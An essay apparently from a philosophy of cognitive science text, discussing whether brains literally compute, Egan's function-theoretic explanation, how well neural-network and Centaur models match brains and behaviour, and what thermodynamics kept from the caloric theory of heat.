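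In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff draws a stronger conclusion than Chirimuuta does from the idealisation of computational models, arguing that we should not be realists about the computational states they describe. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff accepts computational modelling as legitimate science and objects only to the attempt to show that neural systems literally compute. Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that every physical system is subject to noise, so by the same reasoning laptops don't compute either. Sprevak makes the same point, and it is a good one. A model can be approximately true of a brain or a laptop, so anyone who thinks only the laptop computes must find some other difference between them.

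### Can borrowed mathematics describe real causes?

The fluid model of traffic shows that a formalism invented for one field can describe causes in another. Suppose the traffic approaching the jam thins to 10 cars per kilometre, still at 90 kilometres per hour. Then 900 cars an hour arrive, fewer than the 1,000 that pass each point in the jam. The same calculation gives (900 − 1,000)/(100 − 10), or about −1.1 kilometres per hour, so the back of the jam moves forwards and the jam gets shorter. The formula gives the effect of changing the traffic because it relies on the number of cars being conserved, as the amount of water is. Other parts of fluid dynamics don't apply to traffic. Water behind pushes the water in front, but drivers respond mainly to the car ahead.

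The formula for colour vision can pass the same kind of test. For the brighter yellow light, L is 60, M is 50 and the result is 0. If an experimenter changes the light so that L rises to 70 and M stays at 50, the result should rise to 10. If M rises to 60 instead and L stays at 60, the result should fall to −12. If the cell added its inputs, both changes would increase its response. An experimenter can therefore find out whether the cell subtracts, even though people invented subtraction for other purposes.

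Models known to be false can also have measurable consequences. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, suggests assuming an idealisation and inferring what we should observe if it were true, as biologists do when they study how common different versions of a gene are. But a false assumption can lead to a correct prediction without identifying any cause. The colour formula does more than predict correctly if changing each input separately changes the cell's response in the direction the formula predicts.

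This is a problem for haptic realism. Haueis reports an objection by Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues, who point out that interacting with a brain is itself causal. Such causes either depend on our minds or they don't, so it is hard to stay neutral. The experimenter chooses the lights and which cell to record from, but doesn't choose whether the cell fires less when the M cones respond more. The direction of that effect is not a simplification that suits the researcher, although the exact weights and the assumption that the inputs combine by simple subtraction may well be.

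*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) holds that implementing a computation is a matter of causal structure. If so, an accurate causal model that uses a computational formalism may be enough to make it true that the cell literally computes. Richmond could accept this without conceding anything, because adding that the cell computes would not improve the explanation of colour vision. Piccinini's account also requires a function, and Shagrir's requires content, so on either account the experiment with the lights would not be enough to show that the cell computes.

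Not every part of a borrowed model has to correspond to a cause. The algorithm for colour vision that Richmond describes weights, adds and subtracts the cones' responses, then plots the results in a three-dimensional space. Researchers can look for cells that add and subtract. The plotting might be another process in the brain, or it might only be a convenient way for scientists to record which colours look alike. To decide, researchers would have to work out what someone would see differently if that process were disrupted and the earlier steps stayed the same.

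## Explaining a capacity by the mathematical function it computes

Describing the visual system as subtracting one cone type's response from another's helps to explain colour vision partly because we already understand subtraction. Egan builds a general account of computational models on this idea and sets it out in detail in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017). The account relies on a reading of Marr that a 1995 paper had already defended.

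A function-theoretic explanation starts from something an animal can be observed to do. The theorist proposes that part of the animal computes a certain mathematical function, usually one that mathematicians already understand well, and shows how computing it enables the animal to do this in its normal surroundings. For example, the Tunisian desert ant wanders about in search of food and then runs straight back to its nest. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel explained this by proposing that the ant computes its displacement from the nest, which gets it home only because the nest stays in place. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north has to run 50 metres in a straight line, which takes it 30 metres west and 40 metres south.

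It matters for the triviality problem that cognitive scientists start with something a creature can do and ask how it does it, rather than picking a computation and asking whether some object implements it. Putnam's rock has no known ability that calls for such an explanation. Egan doubts that anyone can conclusively rule out strange implementations, but points out that no one could make money selling a rock as a calculator. Even if changes among the rock's quantum states mirrored addition, customers couldn't read off the answers. Similarly, a nervous system can use only differences that its cells can detect, so researchers should look for the computation at that level.

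### Reaching for a cup

In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Egan divides Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's model of how people reach for things into three computations. Suppose your right arm is stretched out in front of you and there is a cup to your right, closer to your body. We can write each position as the number of centimetres to the right of the point you are looking at, then the number forward from it. Your hand is at (0, 20), the cup is at (30, −10) and your shoulder is at (0, −40). Your upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long.

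| What the brain computes | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The hand's position, from the joint angles | f(θ) = X_hand | arm straight ahead, elbow straight: (0, 20) |
| The displacement, from the two positions | X_cup − X_hand = D | (30, −10) − (0, 20) = (30, −30) |
| The change in the joint angles, from the displacement | g(D) = Δθ | shoulder turns 90° outwards, elbow bends 90° |

To reach for a cup, the brain has to work out where the cup is, using the image in the eye and the direction of the eyes and head. The joint rotations it computes depend on the arm's starting posture as well as the displacement from hand to cup, since the same displacement can require different rotations when the arm starts in a different posture. While the hand moves, the brain keeps updating the displacement until it reaches zero.

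The middle step is ordinary vector subtraction, which isn't specific to hands. Egan compares it to plotting a ship's course to buried treasure. If the ship is 20 miles north of its home port, and the treasure is 30 miles east and 10 miles south of the port, the ship must sail 30 miles east and 30 miles south. Knowing how subtraction works also lets us predict new cases. If you look at the cup instead, its position becomes (0, 0) and your hand's becomes (−30, 30), but the displacement is still (30, −30).

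The model also explains some failures. If a drunk person's motor system calculated (36, −36), the hand would stop about 8.5 centimetres past the cup. Egan considers such a miscalculation "a perfectly good explanation" of overshooting. A muscle spasm could send the hand to the same place without any miscalculation. Someone reaching for a coin in a pool may also miss, even if the subtraction is correct, because light bends at the water's surface, so the coin is not where it appears.

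### What the explanation needs

On this account, explaining how people reach for a cup requires:

- an observed capacity, including the circumstances in which it fails
- a function that we understand independently of the brain
- physical states that correspond to the function's inputs and outputs, where the input states cause the right output state across the whole range of inputs, not just those that happened to occur
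- facts about the surroundings that make the function useful, such as that light usually travels straight from the cup to the eye.

Explaining reaching by the function computed does not require knowing which cells do the subtracting. Shadmehr and Wise suggest that the three computations take place in the posterior parietal, premotor and primary motor cortex, but the subtraction explains the reach even if they are wrong. Egan compares this to explaining a forest fire by saying that someone started it deliberately. That is informative without the chemistry of burning wood, although a complete explanation would include the chemistry, just as a complete explanation of reaching would include the algorithm and the cells.

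Researchers also do not have to wait for Chalmers's account of implementation. Egan grants for the sake of argument that the account excludes Putnam's rock, but objects that describing a simple function as one of Chalmers's complex automata can add structure that isn't there. She also thinks Chalmers's general thesis is too broad. If a theory counts as computational merely because it describes causal mechanisms, doorbells and mousetraps are computing devices too. Egan still relies on a simple account of implementation, which is the requirement about physical states in the list.

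### Everyday content as a gloss

It is natural to say that one state in your brain represents where the cup is and another represents where your hand is. Egan has no objection to talking this way, but thinks the explanation could do without it. She distinguishes two kinds of content. A state's mathematical content is the input or output of the function that it corresponds to, such as the pair (30, −30). Its cognitive content is something in the world, such as the way to the cup. Cognitive content, in her view, is not part of the theory proper. It belongs to an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the mathematics with the capacity we wanted to explain. ("Intentional" here means being about something, not being deliberate.)

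A frog, for example, snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. The brain state that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", since all three usually occur together. For Egan, the choice depends on whether we want to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the working of its visual system.

Egan also imagines a mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate responds to shadows, which helps its owner see what is where. A publisher wants to sell one textbook on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a word that covers both edges and shadows. Sales fall because readers on each planet now need an appendix to understand how their own vision works. The mathematical function and the cells are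 the same on both planets, so Egan concludes that the choice between "edge" and "shadow" was for the readers' benefit.

Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends this view to everyday talk about beliefs and to perceptual experience. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that calling a brain state a representation does not assume a special relation between the state and what it is about. On this view, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and people attribute content because doing so is useful. For instance, calling a state a representation of an edge lets us say that it was mistaken when a shadow caused it. But facts about the environment, including reliable correlations between brain states and things in it, are enough to explain why the animal usually succeeds.

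Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024), doubts that mathematical contents are always enough. Miscomputing the square root of 75 would not explain why someone failed to grasp a cup unless 75 was, say, an estimate of the distance to the cup. This is correct in that the pair (36, −36) explains the overshoot only if it has some connection with space. But the connection might be purely causal, with the positions of the cup and the hand affecting one state and that state affecting the muscles.

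Other critics think that such connections already bring content into the theory. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists identify the relevant brain states by first assigning them content, because they look for activity that correlates with a stimulus or an action. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that researchers have to look for such activity. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao distinguishes brain states by what they represent. Both sides can accept the correlations and still disagree about whether they give a brain state content. Correlation alone probably doesn't, since smoke correlates with fire but, unlike a belief, can't be mistaken.

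### Numbers or presidents?

Facchin also doubts that brain states have definite mathematical content. Suppose a device adds whole numbers from 1 to 9. We could instead take its states to stand for American presidents in order of office, so that it gets Lincoln from Jackson and Harrison rather than 16 from 7 and 9. Nothing in the device makes the numerical interpretation the correct one. If mathematical content is a real part of the theory, Egan seems to need an account of what makes it definite, and Facchin argues that none of the main accounts of computation can provide one. Shagrir's would be circular, because it explains computation by content. Accounts like Chalmers's would give mathematical content to everything, because everything implements some computation. The mechanistic account doesn't settle whether a gate's high voltage means "true" or "false".

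According to Shagrir, Egan answers in the book that odd interpretations explain nothing, because mathematical content is meant to describe how the system's causes are organised. This answer works against the presidents example, because the presidents matter only through their places in the list, and anyone who uses them to predict the device's behaviour is really adding. Shagrir's own example, a gate that seems to compute AND in one arm and OR in another, is harder to dismiss. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the arms differ in how voltages affect their movement, which is a fact about causes, not content.

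These replies leave little of the idea that brain states represent numbers. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reports that Egan's book compares mathematical content to measurement. We say that a stone has a mass of seven grams because relations among masses match relations among numbers, not because the stone has a meaningful connection with the number seven. Orlandi asks whether this deserves to be called content. In 2014, Egan wrote that computational states have their mathematical content essentially, but she now sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". This makes Facchin's objection less serious, because we no longer need to explain how brain states represent numbers, just as we don't need to explain how a stone represents seven grams.

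Another of Facchin's objections concerns neural networks that label pictures. Changing a picture very slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, can make a network confidently give it the wrong label, although people see no difference. Other networks often mislabel the altered picture too, even though their internal numbers are different. Engineers could in principle write down every calculation these networks perform, but the errors surprised them. Some proposed explanations appeal to what the pictures look like. Zhou and Firestone, for example, found that people shown altered pictures could guess the machine's label more often than chance. They suggested that the networks fail to distinguish things that look like a tiger, such as a plush toy, from things that look as if they really are tigers.

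Facchin concludes that cognitive content is sometimes needed. But unlike subtraction, a long list of a network's internal numbers is not a function we already understood. The example therefore shows a limit of function-theoretic explanation more clearly than it shows that content must supply what is missing.

### Does leaving meaning out show that it is unreal?

In her book, Egan predicts that if science explains our cognitive capacities, notions such as representation and content "will eventually drop out of the account". Chirimuuta quotes this passage in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* and warns against reading too much into it. She shares Egan's doubts about reducing meaning to causes. But if scientific explanations are restricted to causes from the start, the absence of meaning from them is not a scientific discovery, and it is no reason to think that meaning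 doesn't exist.

In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan answers that we don't have to choose between the scientific picture of people and the everyday one. She rejects a philosophical mixture of the two, in which a theory of our capacities has to describe them in terms of content, and everyday talk of beliefs is an early version of Fodor's theory of inner sentences. She adds that in practice we can't always separate reasons from causes, because we use beliefs both to predict what people will do and to judge whether they are being rational. Chirimuuta's point doesn't undermine the explanation of reaching, which doesn't need content even if people really do think about cups.

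### Must the parts of the model match the parts of the brain?

The new mechanists hold that explaining a capacity means showing how the parts of a mechanism produce it. One of them, David Kaplan, proposed in 2011 that a model explains something only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. Otherwise, he holds, the model merely describes the behaviour or shows how a brain might produce it. Egan quotes this condition and rejects it, but it reflects a real worry. One system could get displacements by subtracting and another could look them up in an enormous memorised table, and both would move the hand in the same way.

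Egan's main counterexample is a model of how we hold our eyes still. People can keep their eyes in one position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must keep some record of where the eyes are pointing. According to a model by Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem adds up signals about the eyes' movements. If the eyes start straight ahead and then move 10 degrees right, 4 left and 7 right, the total is 13 degrees right. Every unit in the network is connected to every other, and only the state of the entire network corresponds to the total, so no part of the network corresponds to the function's output. Learning that the network is an integrator, a device that keeps a running total, is still informative. If Kaplan's condition could also be met by states of the entire network, Egan argues, it would require only that the brain realises the function somehow, which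 she already accepts.

The counterexample succeeds against Kaplan's condition as Egan reads it, but not against the idea behind it. Seung's model explains how the total persists by describing how the units affect one another, and Egan agrees that this is mechanistic in an intuitive sense. She also reports that Kaplan requires only some of a model's variables to match components, which allows for partial explanations. They still disagree about whether a model explains by matching the mechanism, as Kaplan holds, or by identifying the function, as Egan does. On Egan's view, evidence about the cells makes it more likely that the model is true.

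### Does the brain compute the displacement?

Egan means it literally when she describes a calculator as adding or a brain as subtracting vectors. She also calls the structures that do the computing "as real as written texts, maps and so on". She denies that planets compute Kepler's laws, although the laws describe their orbits, because the solar system has no cognitive capacity that a mathematical capacity could explain.

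On this view, planets and brains differ in what they can do, not in how closely their causes follow a function. The water level in a toilet cistern keeps a running total of inflow minus outflow, much as Seung's network does for eye movements, and a float shuts the valve in response to that level. By Egan's simple account of how a system implements addition, the cistern seems to integrate. She suggests a reply when she says only that computational descriptions are not "fruitfully applied" to doorbells and mousetraps. But whether a description is fruitful depends partly on what we want to explain.

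In the discussion that followed *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff objected that a system might be interpretable as adding without really adding. Egan asked what more a physical system could need in order to add than causal processes that we can interpret as adding. "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world," she wrote. For Egan, to say that the brain computes a function means little more than that its causal processes follow the function over a sufficient range of inputs.

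Anyone who explains reaching by vector subtraction must accept that some state in the brain follows the displacement from hand to cup. If your hand starts 10 centimetres further to the right and the cup stays where it is, that state must change from one that corresponds to (30, −30) to one that corresponds to (20, −30), and your movement must change as a result. For Egan, this is enough to make it literally true that the brain computes. Piccinini would add that the system must have the function of computing, and Shagrir that its states must have content, but the explanation of the reach relies on neither. Someone who reserves the word "compute" for one of these stronger senses can therefore accept the entire explanation without saying that the brain computes. Opponents of the literal claim can thus use Egan's account, even though Egan accepts the claim. But if radical critics such as Chemero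 are right that brain, body and surroundings guide the hand together and that no state in the brain follows the displacement, this argument doesn't help them, because the model would be wrong about reaching whatever "compute" means.

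## Neural-network models: prediction without explanation?

Egan explains reaching by vector subtraction, which people understood long before anyone applied it to the brain. By contrast, the models that now best predict activity in the visual cortex are artificial neural networks, made of layers of simple units that add up weighted signals from the layer below and pass on the result. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network names the objects in photographs correctly. Nobody chooses the weights, and researchers usually can't say in plain terms what a unit in a middle layer computes. Such a network can predict how a brain cell will respond to a new picture without making clear how the animal recognises anything.

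### Scoring a network against a brain

Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network, and record how strongly each neuron fires and how active each unit is. No single unit obviously corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of unit activities that best matches the neuron's responses. They then use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures.

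Suppose the best match for a neuron is three times unit A plus twice unit B. If a new picture gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 5, the predicted response is 40 spikes per second. The model's score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual responses to all the new pictures. Neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore divide the correlation by a "noise ceiling", the highest correlation that this variability allows. A correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives a score of 0.5.

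The method became standard after Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) published *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They applied it to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. They recorded from 168 sites while showing 5,760 pictures of animals, boats, chairs, faces and other objects at varying sizes, positions and angles, and tested thousands of small networks on the same pictures. Among networks tuned to categorise objects, those that did so more accurately also tended to predict IT responses better (a correlation of 0.78), although the tuning did not use the recordings. A larger network, tuned on different objects, explained 48.5% of the variation in firing that was not noise, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted the responses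 of V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input.

The network predicted the neurons' responses better than someone could by knowing only the category of every object, so getting the categories right doesn't fully account for the result. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped the neurons, and that layered networks trained on the same task develop similar responses. This explanation is based on the task and doesn't require understanding the individual weights. It also suggests that as networks get better at recognising objects, they should keep getting better at predicting neurons' responses.

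### Better recognition without a better match

For some years, networks that classified images more accurately also better matched the firing of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the trend has since reversed. Using Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of vision, they compared each network's match to IT with its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy and explained about half of the variation in firing. After that, more accurate networks tended to match IT less well. The same thing happened with a second set of recordings and several hundred networks, 111 of which were as accurate as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, matched IT no better than a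 small network from 2019.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found a plateau instead of a decline in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They scored more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, including brain scans. More training improved the match by less and less, and the most accurate networks matched the recordings only slightly better than the others. When the researchers trained one network further to predict the recordings themselves, its average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The two studies' results may differ partly because Gokce and colleagues averaged over many brain areas, whereas Linsley and colleagues followed the networks that best matched IT. On either result, networks can get much better at recognising objects without becoming more like the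 neurons, so the need to recognise objects can't fully explain why the neurons respond as they do.

Gokce and colleagues also found that networks of very different designs get similar scores. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the picture, much as Marr and Hildreth's model does, while a transformer can compare every patch of the picture with every other. If both get the same score, we can't use the score to tell which design is more like the brain. The score also depends on how many pictures the researchers use to fit the weighted sums. Each doubling of that number raises the score by roughly the same amount, though the network hasn't changed. Gokce and colleagues themselves say that better prediction does not establish a shared mechanism.

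### Planes, pixels and elephant skin

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that the usual sets of pictures don't test which features are responsible for a good prediction. For example, a neuron might fire at 40 spikes per second in response to the shape of a plane and at 10 otherwise, while a network unit responds only to blue backgrounds. If every plane in the set is in a blue sky and every car is on a road, the unit predicts the neuron's firing perfectly. But it would predict 10 spikes per second for a plane on a road and 40 for a car against the sky, the reverse of the neuron's actual rates.

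Yamins and colleagues guarded against this mistake by putting their objects on random backgrounds. Random backgrounds don't separate an object's shape from its surface, however. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while standard networks mostly used texture. Bowers and two colleagues trained networks on pictures in which a single pixel indicated the category, and the networks learned to rely on that pixel. These are controlled experiments, because the researchers change one feature and keep the others the same. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports that Bowers calls for more "severe" tests of this kind, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

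Linsley and colleagues found a similar difference with ordinary photographs. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object, then worked out which pixels most affected each network's output. The network that best matched people's markings captured about half of the variation in them. More accurate networks matched the markings less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

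Supporters of public benchmarks reply that the critics have no better model to offer, that a separate model for each phenomenon would break up the field, and that anyone can add new tests to a benchmark. Bowers et al. answer that they don't want to abandon networks, only to stop researchers from emphasising successful predictions and playing down failures. Adding controlled tests to the benchmarks would address much of this complaint, but not if the results are averaged into a single score. A network that scored 100% on 49 tests and zero on the fiftieth would still average 98%, even if only the fiftieth separated shape from texture.

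Researchers can also use networks to test ideas about which features IT responds to. Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to rely on the parts of the picture that people had marked, and these networks matched IT significantly better. This is some evidence that IT responds to the features people use, and it comes from deliberately changing the network instead of waiting for engineers to produce a more accurate one.

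### Centaur

The same dispute has arisen over a model of human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. One record contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by each key press and the points it won. Centaur predicts the participant's next key press.

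Centaur's score is the average of −log p over all the choices, where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly between two options gives 0.69. For people whose data it had not trained on, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice people made, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the other models when a familiar task came with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships.

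Predicting one choice at a time can be easier than it looks. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, consider a task with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. Suppose someone plays the first machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays the second for 45. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first one, even though a player who followed that rule would never switch machines.

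Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play by itself, adding its own choices to the record as it went. It switched much less clearly than it should have, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur this way on three tasks and reported winnings and exploration much like people's. One of these was the horizon task, which is designed to measure whether people try the less familiar option more often when they have many rounds left to use what they learn. People do, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not show this effect.

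In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University deleted the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur did worse than before but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. The researchers conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the choices instead of understanding the task, as Xie and Zhu had also suggested in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. The "J" test is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the participant in the record keeps pressing other keys, so anyone trying to predict that participant should ignore the order too.

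*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur reads stories about people taking part in experiments and predicts how the stories continue, but never takes part itself. On this view, it performs the same task 160 times rather than 160 different tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could model any data with enough regularity, whether or not they came from people, and describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. For instance, people can usually repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, whereas a language model has the entire text available.

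Binz and colleagues say that the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how it could help. In an experiment on consumer choice, people chose between two products after learning which of four experts had recommended each. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people chose the product with more recommendations and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than earlier theories but much worse than Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

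The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In one, the best expert recommended only product A, the worst recommended both products, and the other two recommended only product B. The rule favours B by three recommendations to two, but the participant chose A. When the researchers changed the rule so that people weigh the number of recommendations against the best expert's opinion, it scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. The new rule is a candidate explanation because it specifies what people take into account and how. Centaur helped the researchers find it by showing which choices were predictable.

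### Copying porcelain and copying computers

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* (2025) that correlating models with brains conflicts with computationalism, which they define as the claim that cognition is, or can be scientifically understood as, computation. They compare two historical attempts to copy something without knowing how its makers made it.

Europeans spent centuries trying to make Chinese porcelain, and in 1708 the alchemist Johann Böttger succeeded in Saxony. The more properties a sample shares with Chinese porcelain, such as whiteness, hardness and translucency, the more confident one can be that it is the same substance. If a sample is almost translucent enough, the recipe may be nearly right.

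In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and by 1971 they had produced their first machines. These had to run IBM's programs and give the same results, but didn't have to resemble IBM's machines inside. One model combined features not found together in any single IBM model. Physical similarity is a poor guide to whether two computers do the same thing. Two identical laptops can show different pictures on their screens, and a single-board computer can play the same film as a laptop despite having quite different hardware.

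Guest and colleagues argue that scientists treat the mind as a substance like porcelain when they say that it computes but judge their networks by how well the units correlate with neurons. If the mind computes, a system with very different parts could carry out the same computation, so a low correlation would not show that a model is wrong. A high correlation would not show that it is right, either. Guest and colleagues leave open whether to give up computationalism, but either way they reject the attempt to reverse engineer the mind, because nobody engineered it. A related commentary, *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* (2026), holds that computationalists shouldn't expect their models to make numerical predictions at all.

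The charge of inconsistency holds against anyone who treats correlation as a direct measure of how close a model is to the brain's computation, but it is too strong against scientists who want to know which of many possible procedures the brain uses. *Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021) describes two machines that multiply, one digit by digit, as children learn to do at school, and the other by repeated addition. Both give the right answers, but the second takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the first takes about the same time for both. Measurements can therefore distinguish two procedures for the same function, and so can recordings from inside a brain if the procedures predict different recordings.

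The charge doesn't apply to someone who denies that the mind is literally a computation, or who leaves the question open. They can correlate networks with neurons as a meteorologist compares a forecast with the weather. But they can't cite the correlation as evidence that the network and the brain perform the same computation, so they have to say what else would make the network explanatory.

### What prediction leaves out

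Some predictive models are valuable without explaining much. AlphaFold, an example that Namazova and colleagues use, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks without modelling how the protein folds. A network that predicted the activity of neurons equally well could be useful for designing visual implants even if it worked nothing like the brain.

An explanation also has to be right about what would happen if something changed. Testing this with pictures means separating features that usually occur together, as with the cat and the elephant skin. The requirement also applies to the model's parts. If a network is meant to explain how monkeys recognise faces, and a group of its units matches a group of neurons, then disabling those units should impair the network's face recognition in the way that silencing the neurons impairs the monkey's. A high score on new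 pictures doesn't guarantee this, because the fitted sum may draw on units that don't affect the network's answer.

Errors are informative for a similar reason. There are more ways to be wrong than right, so two systems that make the same unusual mistakes are more likely to work alike than two that are merely accurate. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover a rule for sorting cards, which then changes without warning. They sometimes stick to the old rule or stop following the correct one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur made many more of both kinds of error than people do, and that a model designed for the task came closer. Matching errors are not conclusive either, since Centaur might learn to reproduce them with more training on records that contain them.

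None of these tests depends on whether the brain literally computes, and neither does the question of why the function suits the task. Marr and Hildreth could explain why a change of sign in their filter's output marks the place where brightness changes fastest. Nobody can explain most units in a large network as specifically. Yamins and colleagues offered an explanation for the network as a whole, that both it and the visual cortex have to recognise objects. The results of 2025 and 2026 show that this explanation is incomplete, but it does concern something that monkeys and people need to do.

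There is no such reason for Centaur, because it was trained to predict what participants in experiments would do next, while the participants were trying to win points or remember letters. Even if it predicted every choice correctly, its success at prediction would not explain how the participants did their own tasks. The rule about weighing recommendations against the best expert's opinion can help explain how participants chose, because they were trying to choose a good product, and it makes sense to trust a reliable expert more.

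## What thermodynamics kept from the caloric theory of heat

Nobody knows yet which parts of today's models of the mind will last, but we can check which parts of the caloric theory of heat did. Around 1800, most physicists still thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Although no such fluid exists, their theory led to the right formula for the speed of sound and a correct principle about the best possible steam engine. Thermodynamics replaced the theory in the 1850s.

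### A fluid that could hide

The theory's main assumptions were that caloric weighs nothing, that its particles repel one another, that it can't be created or destroyed, and that it can be either "sensible", which raises a body's temperature, or "latent", which stays in the body without registering on a thermometer.

These assumptions explained many familiar facts. Caloric flows from hot bodies to cold ones because its particles push one another towards places where there are fewer of them. Bodies expand when heated because the extra caloric takes up room. The physicist Michael Fowler describes a picture he traces to Newton, in which the atoms of a gas are like soft oranges in a crate and swell as they take up caloric.

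The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black discovered that melting ice stays at 0 °C until all of it has melted, however much heat goes in. If you pour a kilogram of water at 80 °C over a kilogram of ice at 0 °C, you get about two kilograms of water at 0 °C. The caloric theory's explanation was that the caloric from the hot water is still there but has become latent in the melted ice.

Because caloric was supposed to be conserved, experimenters could measure it by mixing hot and cold substances in an insulated vessel, or calorimeter. Suppose someone drops 100 grams of copper at 100 °C into 200 grams of water at 20 °C, and they end up at 23.5 °C. The copper has cooled by 76.5 degrees and the water has warmed by 3.5. If the water gained exactly what the copper lost, then warming a gram of copper by one degree takes (200 × 3.5)/(100 × 76.5), or about 0.09, of the heat that a gram of water needs.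 This is the correct value, and students still measure it this way.

Joseph Fourier and other French mathematicians worked out how heat spreads through solids, including how the Earth has cooled over geological time. Fowler presents this work as an application of the caloric theory and says its methods and results "are all still good". They still hold because heat spreading through a solid does practically no work, so the total amount of heat stays the same, as the theory assumed.

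### The speed of sound

Sound travels through air as a series of small compressions, and it travels faster the more strongly the air resists them. Newton's formula for its speed is

v = √(P/ρ),

where P is the pressure of the air and ρ is its density. At 0 °C and normal pressure, P is about 101,300 newtons per square metre and ρ is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre. As *Newton’s formula for speed of sound in a gas* (2008) works out, this gives 280 metres per second. The measured speed is about 331.

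Newton's formula assumes that the air stays at the same temperature, so that reducing its volume by 1% raises its pressure by 1%. But sudden compression warms air, as in a bicycle pump, and the warming raises the pressure further. In a sound wave, the compressions follow one another too quickly for the heat to escape.

Laplace calculated the size of this effect by reasoning about caloric in a short 1816 paper, *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*. Warming air that is free to expand takes about 1.4 times as much heat as warming it by the same amount in a rigid container. Laplace explained the difference by supposing that some of the caloric becomes latent and makes the air expand, and that compressing the air to its original volume releases this caloric.

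If one unit of heat warms some air at 0 °C by one degree in a rigid container, the same warming takes 1.4 units when the air can expand. The volume increases by 1/273, and the extra 0.4 units go into the expansion. When a sound wave compresses the air by 1/273, on Laplace's account, 0.4 units of latent caloric become sensible and warm the air by 0.4 degrees. The smaller volume raises the pressure by 1/273 and the warming raises it by a further 0.4/273, so the pressure rises 1.4 times as much as Newton assumed. The speed of sound depends on the square root of the air's resistance to compression, so Laplace multiplied Newton's result by the square root of the ratio between the two specific heats. The square root of 1.4 is about 1.18, which raises the calculated speed from 280 to 331 metres per second.

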